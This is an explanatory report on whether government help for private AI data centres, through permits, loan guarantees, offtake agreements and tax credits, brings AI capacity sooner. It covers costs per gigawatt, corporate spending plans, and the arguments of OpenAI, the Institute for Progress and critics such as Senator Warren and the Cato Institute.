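# Government help for private AI data centres, and whether it brings advanced AI sooner

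## How AI data centres get built, and what a government can do to help

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. Engineers measure its size by the power it can draw. The biggest sites now draw about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, which Quartz (2026) compared to the output of a large nuclear plant. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks such sites by satellite, expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Most sites are much smaller, and Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) put the average large American project in the pipeline at 62 megawatts (0.062 GW).

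Private companies own and run most AI data centres, but governments can speed up the work without building anything themselves. The United States has tried to do this since January 2025, when President Trump announced Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank. He went on to sign executive orders on permits. Facilitation is government action that helps private companies build AI capacity they own and run, as opposed to a state-run programme, which the government itself funds, directs and operates. Whether facilitation brings advanced AI sooner depends first on how data centres get built and which step holds up the others.

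### From an empty field to a paying tenant

A developer starts by looking for land, which it chooses mainly for access to electricity. Land with power already available in the main American markets was rising in value by 51% a year in 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). The developer then asks the local utility for a connection. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to join a large power user to the grid. The utility's engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry the load. If they cannot, someone has to build a substation or a new line first. A developer unwilling to wait can put gas turbines on the site, at extra cost.

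A data centre needs approvals from several government offices at once. A county or city decides on zoning and building permits, and state agencies usually handle air permits for turbines and backup generators. Federal agencies get involved when a project involves federal land, protected waters or federal money. Local opposition can delay all of these approvals. Axios counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that were affected by politics in the first quarter of 2026.

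Some technology companies pay for their own data centres, but many sites belong to a developer who borrows against a lease. The tenant signs first, the developer takes the lease to a bank, and the rent repays the loan, so the lender cares at least as much about the tenant's finances as about the developer's. Bank of America recently helped to arrange finance for a gigawatt-scale site in Michigan that a developer is building for Oracle. One of the bank's executives told Gombar, in *Bank of America’s ‘Robust’ AI Data Center Deal Pipeline*, that the question was how to raise $14 billion of debt. The bank treats buildings, power supply and computing equipment as separate things to finance. Tenants can also be part-owners. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Meta has committed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying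 rent on them in 2029 and 2028 respectively.

Construction itself can be quick. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of building to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across the largest American sites. The one-year figure was the company xAI's projection for its own Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the ground, so the range leaves out most of the months spent on land, power and approvals. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default to fit it out and to install and connect the racks of chips, or longer if the cooling or power equipment has not arrived. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in a speech reported by Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* that useful output came four to five months after the equipment was delivered,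 though he was selling a product meant to cut that to one month.

Many of these steps can overlap. A developer can apply for permits while the utility studies the connection, and negotiate with a tenant during both. It can order transformers before clearing the ground, and the tenant can order chips during construction. Large campuses open building by building, so the first hall may be earning rent while crews pour concrete for the last. But some steps have to wait for others. Lenders usually hold back most of the money until the lease, the power and the permits are in hand, and chips can't run without electricity and cooling. The opening date depends on the slowest chain of steps, so shortening any other chain doesn't bring it forward. For example, getting permits six months sooner does little to help a developer whose substation is still two years away.

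### What a gigawatt costs

Published cost estimates run from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, partly because the gigawatt can refer to the power for the servers or for the whole facility. Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity and leave less for chips. The cost also depends on the generation of chip. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, with 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Huang's round figure of $50 billion includes land and power. Bloomberg's scenario for a site near Abilene, Texas, which Exame relayed, is much lower.

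| Estimate for 1 GW | Total | Chips and servers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025, server power | $44bn | $30bn | $14bn |
| Foxconn, via Wccftech, June 2026 | up to $47bn | about $32bn | about $15bn |
| Bloomberg, via Exame, October 2026 | $30bn | $17.1bn | $12.9bn |
| Nvidia, via Asianet Newsable, October 2026 | $50bn | no split | no split |

A reasonable current estimate for the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre is $50 billion. Foxconn's racks account for $32 billion of it. Cushman & Wakefield's average for a new site without chips is $17.6 million per megawatt, which adds another $17.6 billion. Electrical equipment takes 21% of that, or nearly $4 billion, leaving about $14 billion for the buildings, the cooling and the rest of the site. The sources differ in what they count, so the total could easily be off by several billion dollars. The power share is the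 least certain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who put generators and turbines at about 6% of spending, transformers at 5% and uninterruptible power supplies at 4%, which together would be $7.5 billion of this total. The chip share, 64% here, has better support. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking.

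Chips also wear out, or at least go out of date, much faster than buildings. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch AI's inputs imply a bill of about $0.6 billion a year, and Foxconn's chairman expects $1.3 billion.

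This is why developers care more about when power arrives than what it costs. Huang estimated that a gigawatt site could bring in $40 billion a year in revenue, so a three-month delay would postpone $10 billion. He had every reason to give a high figure, and revenue is not profit. Even so, cutting the interest rate on a $14 billion loan by one percentage point would save only $140 million a year.

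### What the largest companies plan to spend

Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Fitzgerald compiled how the four largest spenders' 2026 plans changed over the year.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
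| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The total is nearly three times that of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the company's small cut in October on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the four plans together would buy just under 15 GW in a year if every dollar went on new AI sites. The true number is lower because the budgets also cover warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and much else.

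Until recently, these companies could pay for construction out of what they earned. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express's *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* found that the four and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but generated $542.9 billion of cash from operations, the first such shortfall since 2011. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big spender to announce a spending cut within six months.

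Smaller builders pay more to borrow. Yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, approached 15% in October. Cheaper public credit would help a borrower like CoreWeave a good deal, but it would help Microsoft very little.

### Five roles for a government

As a convener, a government brings companies, utilities and investors together and announces what they intend to build. This help comes before any contract exists, while a project is still looking for partners, money and a tenant. It can work by changing expectations, since an investor may commit because others seem about to.

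A government can help finance a data centre by lending money itself or by issuing a loan guarantee, which is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower defaults. A guarantee lowers the interest rate on the loan. Budget officials record the credit subsidy cost, which is the present value of what they expect the loan or guarantee to cost the government over its lifetime. A backstop is a looser promise, formal or implied, that the government will absorb losses if the venture fails. An implied backstop may not appear in any budget.

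A government can buy computing by taking the tenant's place or by contracting for services that a tenant will supply. It usually does so through an offtake agreement, a contract to buy a facility's future output that both sides sign before construction. The agreement helps the developer borrow, because lenders advance money against revenue they can count on. An anchor customer is a buyer large and reliable enough that a developer can finance a project on its orders.

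A government can act as a landlord by leasing public land to a developer, which influences where the data centre is built. If the land already has a high-capacity power line, the lease may also solve part of the problem of getting power to the site.

Regulators can speed up approvals and interconnection by shortening reviews, dropping them, or letting several run at the same time. What they can change depends on who imposed the requirement. A federal agency, for example, has little power over a county's zoning board.

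None of these roles, applied to a data centre, adds to the world's supply of chips, which take nearly two-thirds of the money.

### What counts as an effect

The opening of a government-supported project doesn't show that the support had any effect. Additionality is the part of a supported investment that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the support. Suppose a government guarantees the loan for a 300-megawatt site that opens in January 2028. Without the guarantee, the company would have opened 200 megawatts on the same day and the other 100 a year later. The guarantee therefore added 100 megawatts for one year and nothing after that, even if the government claims credit for all 300.

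The net gain may be smaller still. If the site took transformers that a rival was waiting for, and this delayed 50 megawatts of the rival's capacity by a year, the net gain would be 50 megawatts. This is crowding out, in which public money displaces private investment. Crowding in is the opposite, in which public money leads to private investment that would not otherwise have happened.

Nobody can observe what the company would have done without government help, so estimates of the help's effect tend to depend on a guess about it. Virginia's legislative auditor used to credit the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres with 90% or 100% of the industry's presence there, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar*. In November 2026 it changed the share to 50.2%. Largely for that reason, its estimate of the state revenue recovered for each dollar of tax forgone fell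 from 48 cents to 22. Georgia's auditors credit a similar exemption with only 30% of their state's data centres.

### From compute to advanced AI

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and researchers expect more of it to bring advanced AI sooner. A model's errors fall fairly predictably as its developers use more compute for training, so a company with more chips can train a better model now, without waiting for better hardware or methods. Its researchers can also test more ideas at once, run more copies of a finished model, or let one work longer on a hard problem. Companies have therefore built larger data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the leading sites of mid-2024 held the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, and that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months.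 But the gains come with each doubling of compute, so a fixed number of extra chips improves models less as the total grows, and a company may use the new chips to serve customers instead of doing research. Adding data centre capacity therefore does not necessarily shorten timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, by a proportional amount.

People who accept this link still disagree about what government help adds. Some say it brings AI capacity sooner, because projects wait for permissions that only a government can give or for loans that private lenders will not make. Sceptics reply that companies with more than $700 billion to spend would have built anyway, and that the help mainly shifts risk from shareholders to taxpayers. Others think a state-run programme would be faster, because a government that pays for the site and uses it does not need a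 lender or a tenant.

Much of the disagreement about government help is over facts. Is the main shortage money, power, permits or chips? What would the same companies have built without government help, and when? Does a site that gets help add to total data centre capacity, or does it take transformers and a grid connection that another site would have used? Who pays if demand for AI falls short? Could a public agency hire the engineers, order the chips and finish the buildings any sooner than the companies already doing it?

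## The case that public help brings AI capacity sooner

OpenAI argued to the White House twice in 2025 that public help would bring AI capacity sooner, and the Trump administration has used similar reasoning to defend its own policies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in its plan for "Special Compute Zones", published in early 2025.

The argument has four parts. Private lenders charge heavily for risks that the state could remove at little cost. Power plants and grid equipment take longer to build than data centres and serve many users, so no single company pays for enough of them. Approvals cause delays that companies can't make up by spending more. Rival countries already help their own builders. Each part supports a different kind of help, so someone could accept the case for faster permits, for example, and reject the case for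 loans.

### What OpenAI asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan that data centres need a great deal of capital and that newcomers competing with "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) have the most trouble raising it. He supported government guarantees and offtake agreements, which would give the government the compute it needed and show investors there would be demand. He also backed tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). His other proposals included a law to build power transmission lines, as ambitious as the 1956 act behind the interstate highways, and "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits for new power plants.

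By October the emphasis had moved to electricity and the factories that make grid equipment. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) proposed a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. The United States had added 51 GW in 2024, he wrote, and China 429 GW. He made four requests for public money:

- a wider version of the tax credit for chip factories, worth 35% according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), so that it also covered grid equipment, AI servers and data centres;
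- grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers;
- federal loans and grants for transmission lines;
- a reserve of copper, aluminium, processed rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

He also wanted faster reviews under the clean air and clean water laws, and a fast track for simple projects waiting to join the grid.

Critics soon read the October letter as a request for a backstop. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants that could prop up its own data centres. The October letter proposed those guarantees for manufacturers, not for data centre companies. But the tax credit would have gone directly to data centres, and the March submission had supported guarantees for AI infrastructure in general.

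### Risks that lenders won't take

The Institute for Progress bases its case on what it calls the cost of uncertainty. The developer of a new power plant needs shareholders, lenders and a customer willing to sign an offtake agreement, and each is more willing to commit once the others have. An investor who can't quantify a possible delay asks for a very high minimum return. A plant that looks profitable on ordinary forecasts may therefore never get funded.

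One of the Institute's examples is NuScale, the first company to win American approval for a small modular reactor design. A group of utilities in Utah had agreed to buy 26% of a planned plant's output. After swings in material prices and interest rates pushed up the cost, NuScale asked them to buy 80% at a price about 50% higher. They refused, and the project fell through.

Data centre owners have their own reason to avoid paying for power plants. The Institute estimates that AI chips last about four years, while a gas plant takes closer to 20 to pay for itself. An owner will replace the chips several times in that period and could move to a site with cheaper power each time, so one that expects to have this choice won't want to own the plant.

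The claim that the state can remove risk cheaply is most convincing when the state caused the risk. If an agency might take one year or four to decide on a permit, investors demand a higher return for the uncertainty, and a firm deadline would cost the agency fairly little. But no government can remove the risk that a new type of reactor runs over budget, and a federal loan only moves part of that risk to taxpayers.

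The Institute wants the government both to shorten the delays it causes and to share the technical risks. For example, the Department of Energy can't pay out any of a loan until the environmental review is finished, so the developer of a small reactor might first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing. The Institute proposes releasing the money in stages as the developer reaches agreed milestones. This would help most in the early years of a project, when private money is hardest to find.

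The best objection is that the largest technology companies can afford to take these risks themselves, as the Institute concedes.

### Power that takes longer than the data centre

A new transmission line takes ten years on average, according to the Institute, far longer than even the largest data centres take to build. A gas plant can be ready in three if the developer can get turbines, but the Institute cited reports that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. Lehane wrote in October that other critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found essentially no spare generating capacity for new data centres. In its high-growth scenario, they could need more than 80 GW by 2030.

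Technology companies don't simply pay for more transmission lines themselves because a line also helps households, factories and rival data centres, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay. Lehane pointed out in March that the parties have to agree on whose electricity bills will cover a new line. Economists call it a market failure when an investment worth making for society as a whole doesn't happen because no investor can collect enough of the benefit.

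Suppliers and buyers can also end up waiting for each other. The Institute describes this problem in the nuclear industry, where manufacturers won't expand without firm orders and customers won't order until they trust the manufacturers to deliver. It cites an estimate that bulk ordering could lower the cost of the first reactors by about 15%. A government could end the wait by placing orders itself or lending to the factories. Lehane made a similar argument about transformers, switchgear and cables in his October letter, claiming that direct funding could cut waiting times "from years to months". He didn't estimate how much money or how many factories this would take.

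Both organisations also want the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One part allows the government to put orders at the front of a supplier's queue. This would get turbines to a data centre sooner, but only by making another customer wait longer. Another part lets it lend money or promise purchases to expand production, which could increase the total supply.

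The Institute's most detailed calculation is for advanced geothermal power, in which a developer pumps water through hot, fractured rock. It assumes that one injection well and two production wells would generate 10 MW, so a 5 GW site would need 1,500 wells. The Institute thinks this is achievable within five years, because companies in five American oil and gas regions had recently drilled enough wells over a similar period to support more than 130 GW at the same output per well. Drilling crews and rigs are therefore unlikely to be the constraint. But the calculation also assumes that the rock will produce as hoped and that investors will pay, and the pilot project the Institute cites had produced only 3.5 MW.

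Against all this, the technology companies could afford to order the power themselves, since electricity is such a small part of their costs.

### Time lost to approvals

The administration's case rests mainly on faster permits. President Trump's *Executive Order 14318*, issued in July 2025, presents data centres as part of a plan to extend America's lead in critical technologies. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*, the order tells agencies to speed up permits and to offer loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, told GovCIO Media that government should be "an enabler of the private sector". WMBD Radio reported that he later ruled out a federal bailout but promised easier permitting and power generation.

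A company can pay more to get a turbine or a construction crew sooner, but it can't pay an agency to finish a review faster or a court to rule earlier. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, one of the researchers behind the Institute's plan, called permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits the key barrier, ahead of energy supply. His example, which Lehane also used, was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete. The Institute's written plan instead names new round-the-clock power as the greatest bottleneck. The two views are compatible if slow permits are a large part of why new power takes so long.

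Federal help can cause delay. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which can include lending money to a project or leasing it land. A developer who accepts a federal loan may face a review that a privately financed project on private land would avoid. The Institute proposes using categorical exclusions, which exempt types of activity from detailed study because their effects are usually small. An exclusion can shorten a review from months or years to weeks, and more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used one in the 2022 fiscal year.

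The Institute also suggests a much more aggressive use of the Defense Production Act. The Act allows certain loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and the Institute thinks this wording might let agencies waive environmental reviews or even override local zoning. It admits that this would break with current practice.

In OpenAI's most practical proposal on approvals, Lehane wanted regulators to let a data centre connect before the utility had finished upgrading the network, as long as the centre agreed to cut its power use when the grid neared its limit. Texas already does something similar. The owner would lose some computing time but open earlier, which could be a good trade if the cuts were short and rare.

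Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, object that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves the developer to arrange power, finance and construction.

### Competing offers from abroad

Supporters also point to the help that other governments give. The Institute says the state-owned Bank of China has committed about $140 billion to AI data centres and other infrastructure for Chinese companies. Gulf states offer cheap energy and have sovereign wealth funds that can pay construction costs upfront. In March, Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars available for AI infrastructure would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States moved too slowly. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, said the choice was between building AI in America and sending the infrastructure and jobs offshore.

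In an earlier paper, the Institute for Progress estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad if those trends continued. This compares worldwide demand with American supply, so it can't show how much American demand would go unmet.

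The Institute cares about location partly because of security. It argues that AI companies spend too little on protecting their models from foreign spies, because a company that spends more may fall behind its competitors, while the public bears much of the harm from a theft. Under its plan, companies would get faster access to power only if they agreed to strict security requirements. Underspending on security is also a market failure, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily speed up construction, and the security work could take extra time.

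The main weakness of the foreign-competition argument is that subsidies may move a data centre from one country to another without adding to the world's compute or making it available sooner.

### What the supporters expect to gain

The figures that supporters give are mostly targets or conditions rather than estimates of what government help would add.

| Source | Main argument | Figure | What it measures |
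|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, March 2025 | Access to finance | About 12 months | How much sooner federal agencies could use new AI services if security checks were simpler |
| Lehane, October 2025 | Power and grid equipment | 100 GW a year | Target for new American generating capacity for all uses |
| White House, July 2025 | Approvals | More than 100 MW | New power demand a data centre needs to qualify for support |
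| Institute for Progress, early 2025 | Uncertainty over costs and permits | 5 GW or more | Goal for a single AI cluster in a Special Compute Zone |

The eligibility figure comes from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The 12 months is the table's only clear time saving, and it concerns the government's use of software. OpenAI's 100 GW would be nearly double what the country added in 2024, but much of it would replace old plants or serve other customers. The Institute hoped its zones would eventually total tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

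OpenAI had a large financial interest in the policies it recommended. By October, Lehane was reporting nearly 7 GW of planned Stargate capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. A 35% tax credit on the full cost of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt site would be worth $17.5 billion. The owner would claim it, but a tenant such as OpenAI could expect some of the benefit in lower rent. Cheaper public finance would also narrow the advantage of rivals such as Microsoft and Google, which can borrow more easily. OpenAI also hoped to help supply any additional compute the government bought, and the October letter proposes a "Classified Stargate" of secure data centres for government work.

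OpenAI's stake in the outcome doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake. The Institute for Progress, which doesn't sell computing, agrees with OpenAI. But on priority orders for power equipment, OpenAI's March submission names the same four types of equipment as the Institute's plan, in almost the same words, so their agreement on that point shouldn't count as two independent assessments.

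## The case that companies would build anyway and taxpayers carry the risk

Opponents of public help for AI data centres make three claims, which are in some tension with each other. The first is that companies already have the money and the motive to build, so public money pays for what they had planned. The second is that guarantees leave the profits with shareholders and pass the losses to taxpayers. The third is that public credit keeps weak projects going and makes a later crash worse, which would slow AI. Free-market writers mostly argue that the help is unnecessary, while critics of corporate power worry more about who bears the losses.

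### Companies that already have the money

Lincicome (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is* that demand for AI is so strong that companies will build American data centres without subsidies. He criticises the tax breaks that states and towns offer. Virginia's exemption alone cost more than $1 billion in 2024. He compares these deals to subsidies for sports stadiums, where the owner gets governments to bid against each other.

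Lincicome doesn't estimate how many projects would go ahead without help, but his claim is easier to defend for the whole country than for one state. Virginia's auditors attribute about half of the state's data centres to the exemption, but a company that turned down Virginia could have built in Ohio on the same schedule. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) counts about forty states that subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project that creates 10 jobs and invests $25 million pays no state or local sales tax. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $25 million buys half a megawatt, so practically any AI data centre would qualify.

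Federal money could be wasted in the same way. If Microsoft had already decided to build a site and then claimed the 35% tax credit that OpenAI has proposed, the credit would add no compute.

A writer from the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri, argued in RedState's *Should We Be Handing Out Subsidies to Data Center Developers?* (2026) that the largest technology companies lack electricity and time, not cash. The companies were about to sign a White House pledge to supply and pay for their own power, which the writer argued they would have fought if they were short of cash. Delays in permits or grid connections can cost them more than a local tax break is worth.

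Supporters of government help can accept all of this and still want faster permits. A company may be certain to build but unable to start until an agency decides, and in that case a quicker decision brings the compute sooner. The claim that companies would build anyway is therefore a good reason not to give the largest ones money, but it is not an argument against shortening their reviews.

Supporters can also reply that not every builder is rich. West (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. West co-directs the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so she isn't trying to help the case for subsidies. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan estimate of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years.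 The bank's analysts calculated that the companies' own cash, shareholders and the main debt markets could cover all but $1.4 trillion of this, and they labelled the remainder "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

Both forecasts assume the spending plans will go ahead, though companies that can't raise the money could build less. J.P. Morgan also finances data centres, so it would benefit if the government took some of the risk. Still, the forecasts make it harder to argue that private money will cover everything the industry has planned.

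Some of the companies' own cash also depends on tax policy. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) estimates that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal tax in 2025, about what one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs. They would not necessarily have built a gigawatt less if they had paid it.

### Private profits and public losses

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in two letters that OpenAI wanted the public to carry its risks. She sent one to David Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, in November 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had recently suggested a federal backstop for chip financing and then withdrawn the idea. In the text published by the committee, Warren alleged that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the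 wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. She had no direct evidence of such a plan, but pointed to the company's debt-funded deals and its losses, which exceeded three dollars for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House what help the administration planned to give AI companies, whether officials had discussed a backstop with them, and how taxpayers would share in any gains. The White House didn't reply, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

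In January, Warren (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's finances. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Warren assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, a total of $1.1 trillion, which left a gap of $300 billion. She did not count the $90 billion that OpenAI then expected to take in during 2026 and 2027. But she also assumed that all revenue could go to computing, although the company has many other bills, so the gap could well be larger than she calculated.

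OpenAI's partners borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so a federal guarantee on loans to CoreWeave or Oracle would help OpenAI even if it never applied for one. This weakens Altman's assurance, reported in Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*, that the company didn't want guarantees for its data centres and had discussed them only for chip factories.

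In both letters, Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but objected to terms that would put taxpayers at risk while executives and investors took the gains. She asked Altman how much a guarantee would reduce OpenAI's borrowing costs and whether the company would share the benefit with the public, but not how much less it would build without the help.

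Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data centre. If the project succeeds, the lender is repaid and the owner keeps the profit. If it fails and the chips and buildings sell for $4 billion, the government pays the lender the other $6 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, the government's expected loss is $600 million. That loss is the same whether or not the owner would have built without the guarantee, so the complaint that owners keep the profits while taxpayers carry the risk doesn't depend on whether the help speeds anything up.

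Supporters can reply that the government could charge the borrower a $600 million fee, and taxpayers would then break even on average. But data centre loans are likely to fail together, and a fee based on normal times would not cover the losses when they do. A slump in demand for AI would hurt many tenants at once, and the chips would sell for much less than $4 billion if every lender was trying to sell them.

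Giving the public part of the gain would also make the bargain fairer. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared AI companies to nineteenth-century railways. Railway companies used government subsidies to build private monopolies, and regulators later had to force them to open their tracks to others. He wants any public money for AI infrastructure to pay for wider access to it.

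The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* goes further and claims that the bailout has already begun. It defines a bailout as support that prevents the collapse of a company or industry. Its examples include tax credits, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. But Microsoft was in no danger of collapse, and most of these measures are subsidies rather than bailouts under the Institute's own definition.

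### Public credit and a crash

The bubble argument starts from the gap between what companies spend on AI and what customers pay for it. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify the investment they expected, according to Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research group. Consultants at Bain put the figure at $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17 billion in 2025. By March 2026 each was earning at a rate of about $19 billion a year, and their revenue has kept growing quickly since, so the 2025 total now overstates the gap.

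Ramzanali expects that if investors lose patience, the largest companies will stop building data centres, especially those they don't own, and cut research. Firms that rent out chips could go bankrupt. Money might stay scarce for years, as it did for many internet companies after 2000. The Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak.

Public credit could make this worse. A lender with a federal guarantee has less reason to check whether the tenant can pay the rent, so it may finance a site it would otherwise have refused. The new site competes with the others for customers. If demand is lower than expected, rents fall at all of them, and sound projects may fail along with weak ones. The government then faces losses on its own guarantees and may lend more to avoid them. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes a similar escalation in 2008, when officials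 rescued the bank Bear Stearns, then two mortgage companies, then the insurer AIG and finally Wall Street as a whole.

Public credit might plausibly have this effect, but most of the evidence for a bubble comes from private finance. Ramzanali lists subsidies among the possible causes of a crash, yet his most worrying examples are private deals. In one, Google guaranteed the financing of an $8 billion data centre for Anthropic, which it invests in and sells to. Public lending has been small by comparison. The Three Mile Island loan was less than 1% of the $121 billion of new debt that West reports the big technology companies issued in 2025. An implied promise of rescue could matter more, since investors may take bigger risks if they expect one, but its effect is very hard to measure.

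Supporters of public help have several answers. Tangermann reports in *No Bailouts* that Sacks ruled out a bailout and said other companies would replace any that failed. Much of what OpenAI requested in October 2025 was for power lines and grid-equipment factories, which would still be useful after an AI crash. Faster approvals might also make a crash less likely. West cites a *Financial Times* finding that 40% of the data centres planned for 2026 were behind schedule, and warns that such delays increase financial risk because revenue arrives late.

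A crash wouldn't destroy existing chips. Ramzanali expects bankrupt owners to sell data centres cheaply, and he wants public bodies to buy some of them. The main loss would be the compute that companies didn't build. If the size of the largest data centre would otherwise have kept doubling every seven months, a one-year halt would leave it at less than a third of what it could have been.

### Whether all three claims can be true

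If companies would have built the same sites on the same dates without government help, that help can't bring advanced AI any sooner, and the objection to it is that it's wasteful and unfair. Anyone who argues that public credit will feed a bubble is assuming instead that loans will support weak projects that would otherwise have failed. They have to accept that public credit will add compute before it leads to a glut of data centres.

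Some critics of government help disagree about whether it is needed. Lincicome thinks the industry needs no subsidies, while *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, claims that the entire build-out depends on subsidies, tax breaks and cheap credit. More plausibly, the need varies by company. A guarantee would change little for Microsoft. CoreWeave might build much more with one, but it is also much more likely to default.

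The borrowers who would add the most compute with public credit are often the ones most likely to leave taxpayers with a loss, which complicates the argument for both sides. A guarantee could also mean more compute in 2027 but less in 2030, if the extra building led to a deeper crash.

### What the critics want instead

Free-market critics want the government out of the business altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) calls the entanglement of government and industry the most imminent source of risk. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Cato analysts Huddleston and DeHaven worry more that officials will have the power to choose companies at all than that they will back the wrong one.

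Critics of corporate power disagree about public support for companies. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), the tax law scholar Andrew Leahey accepts industrial policy only if companies share revenue with local communities and repay the support when promised benefits don't appear. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to repeal federal subsidies and attach conditions to any that remain. Its conditions, set out in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, include a ban on share buybacks and a $5 million limit on executives' pay, and it warns against using them to justify new funding.

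Ramzanali opposes a bailout, but if Congress approves one anyway, he wants the public to get something in return, such as shares in the companies. He also proposes a "public cloud", a government-owned computing service built partly from failed data centres. A columnist in The Blaze objects that once the public owns part of an AI company, politicians will justify every later favour as protecting the public's stake.

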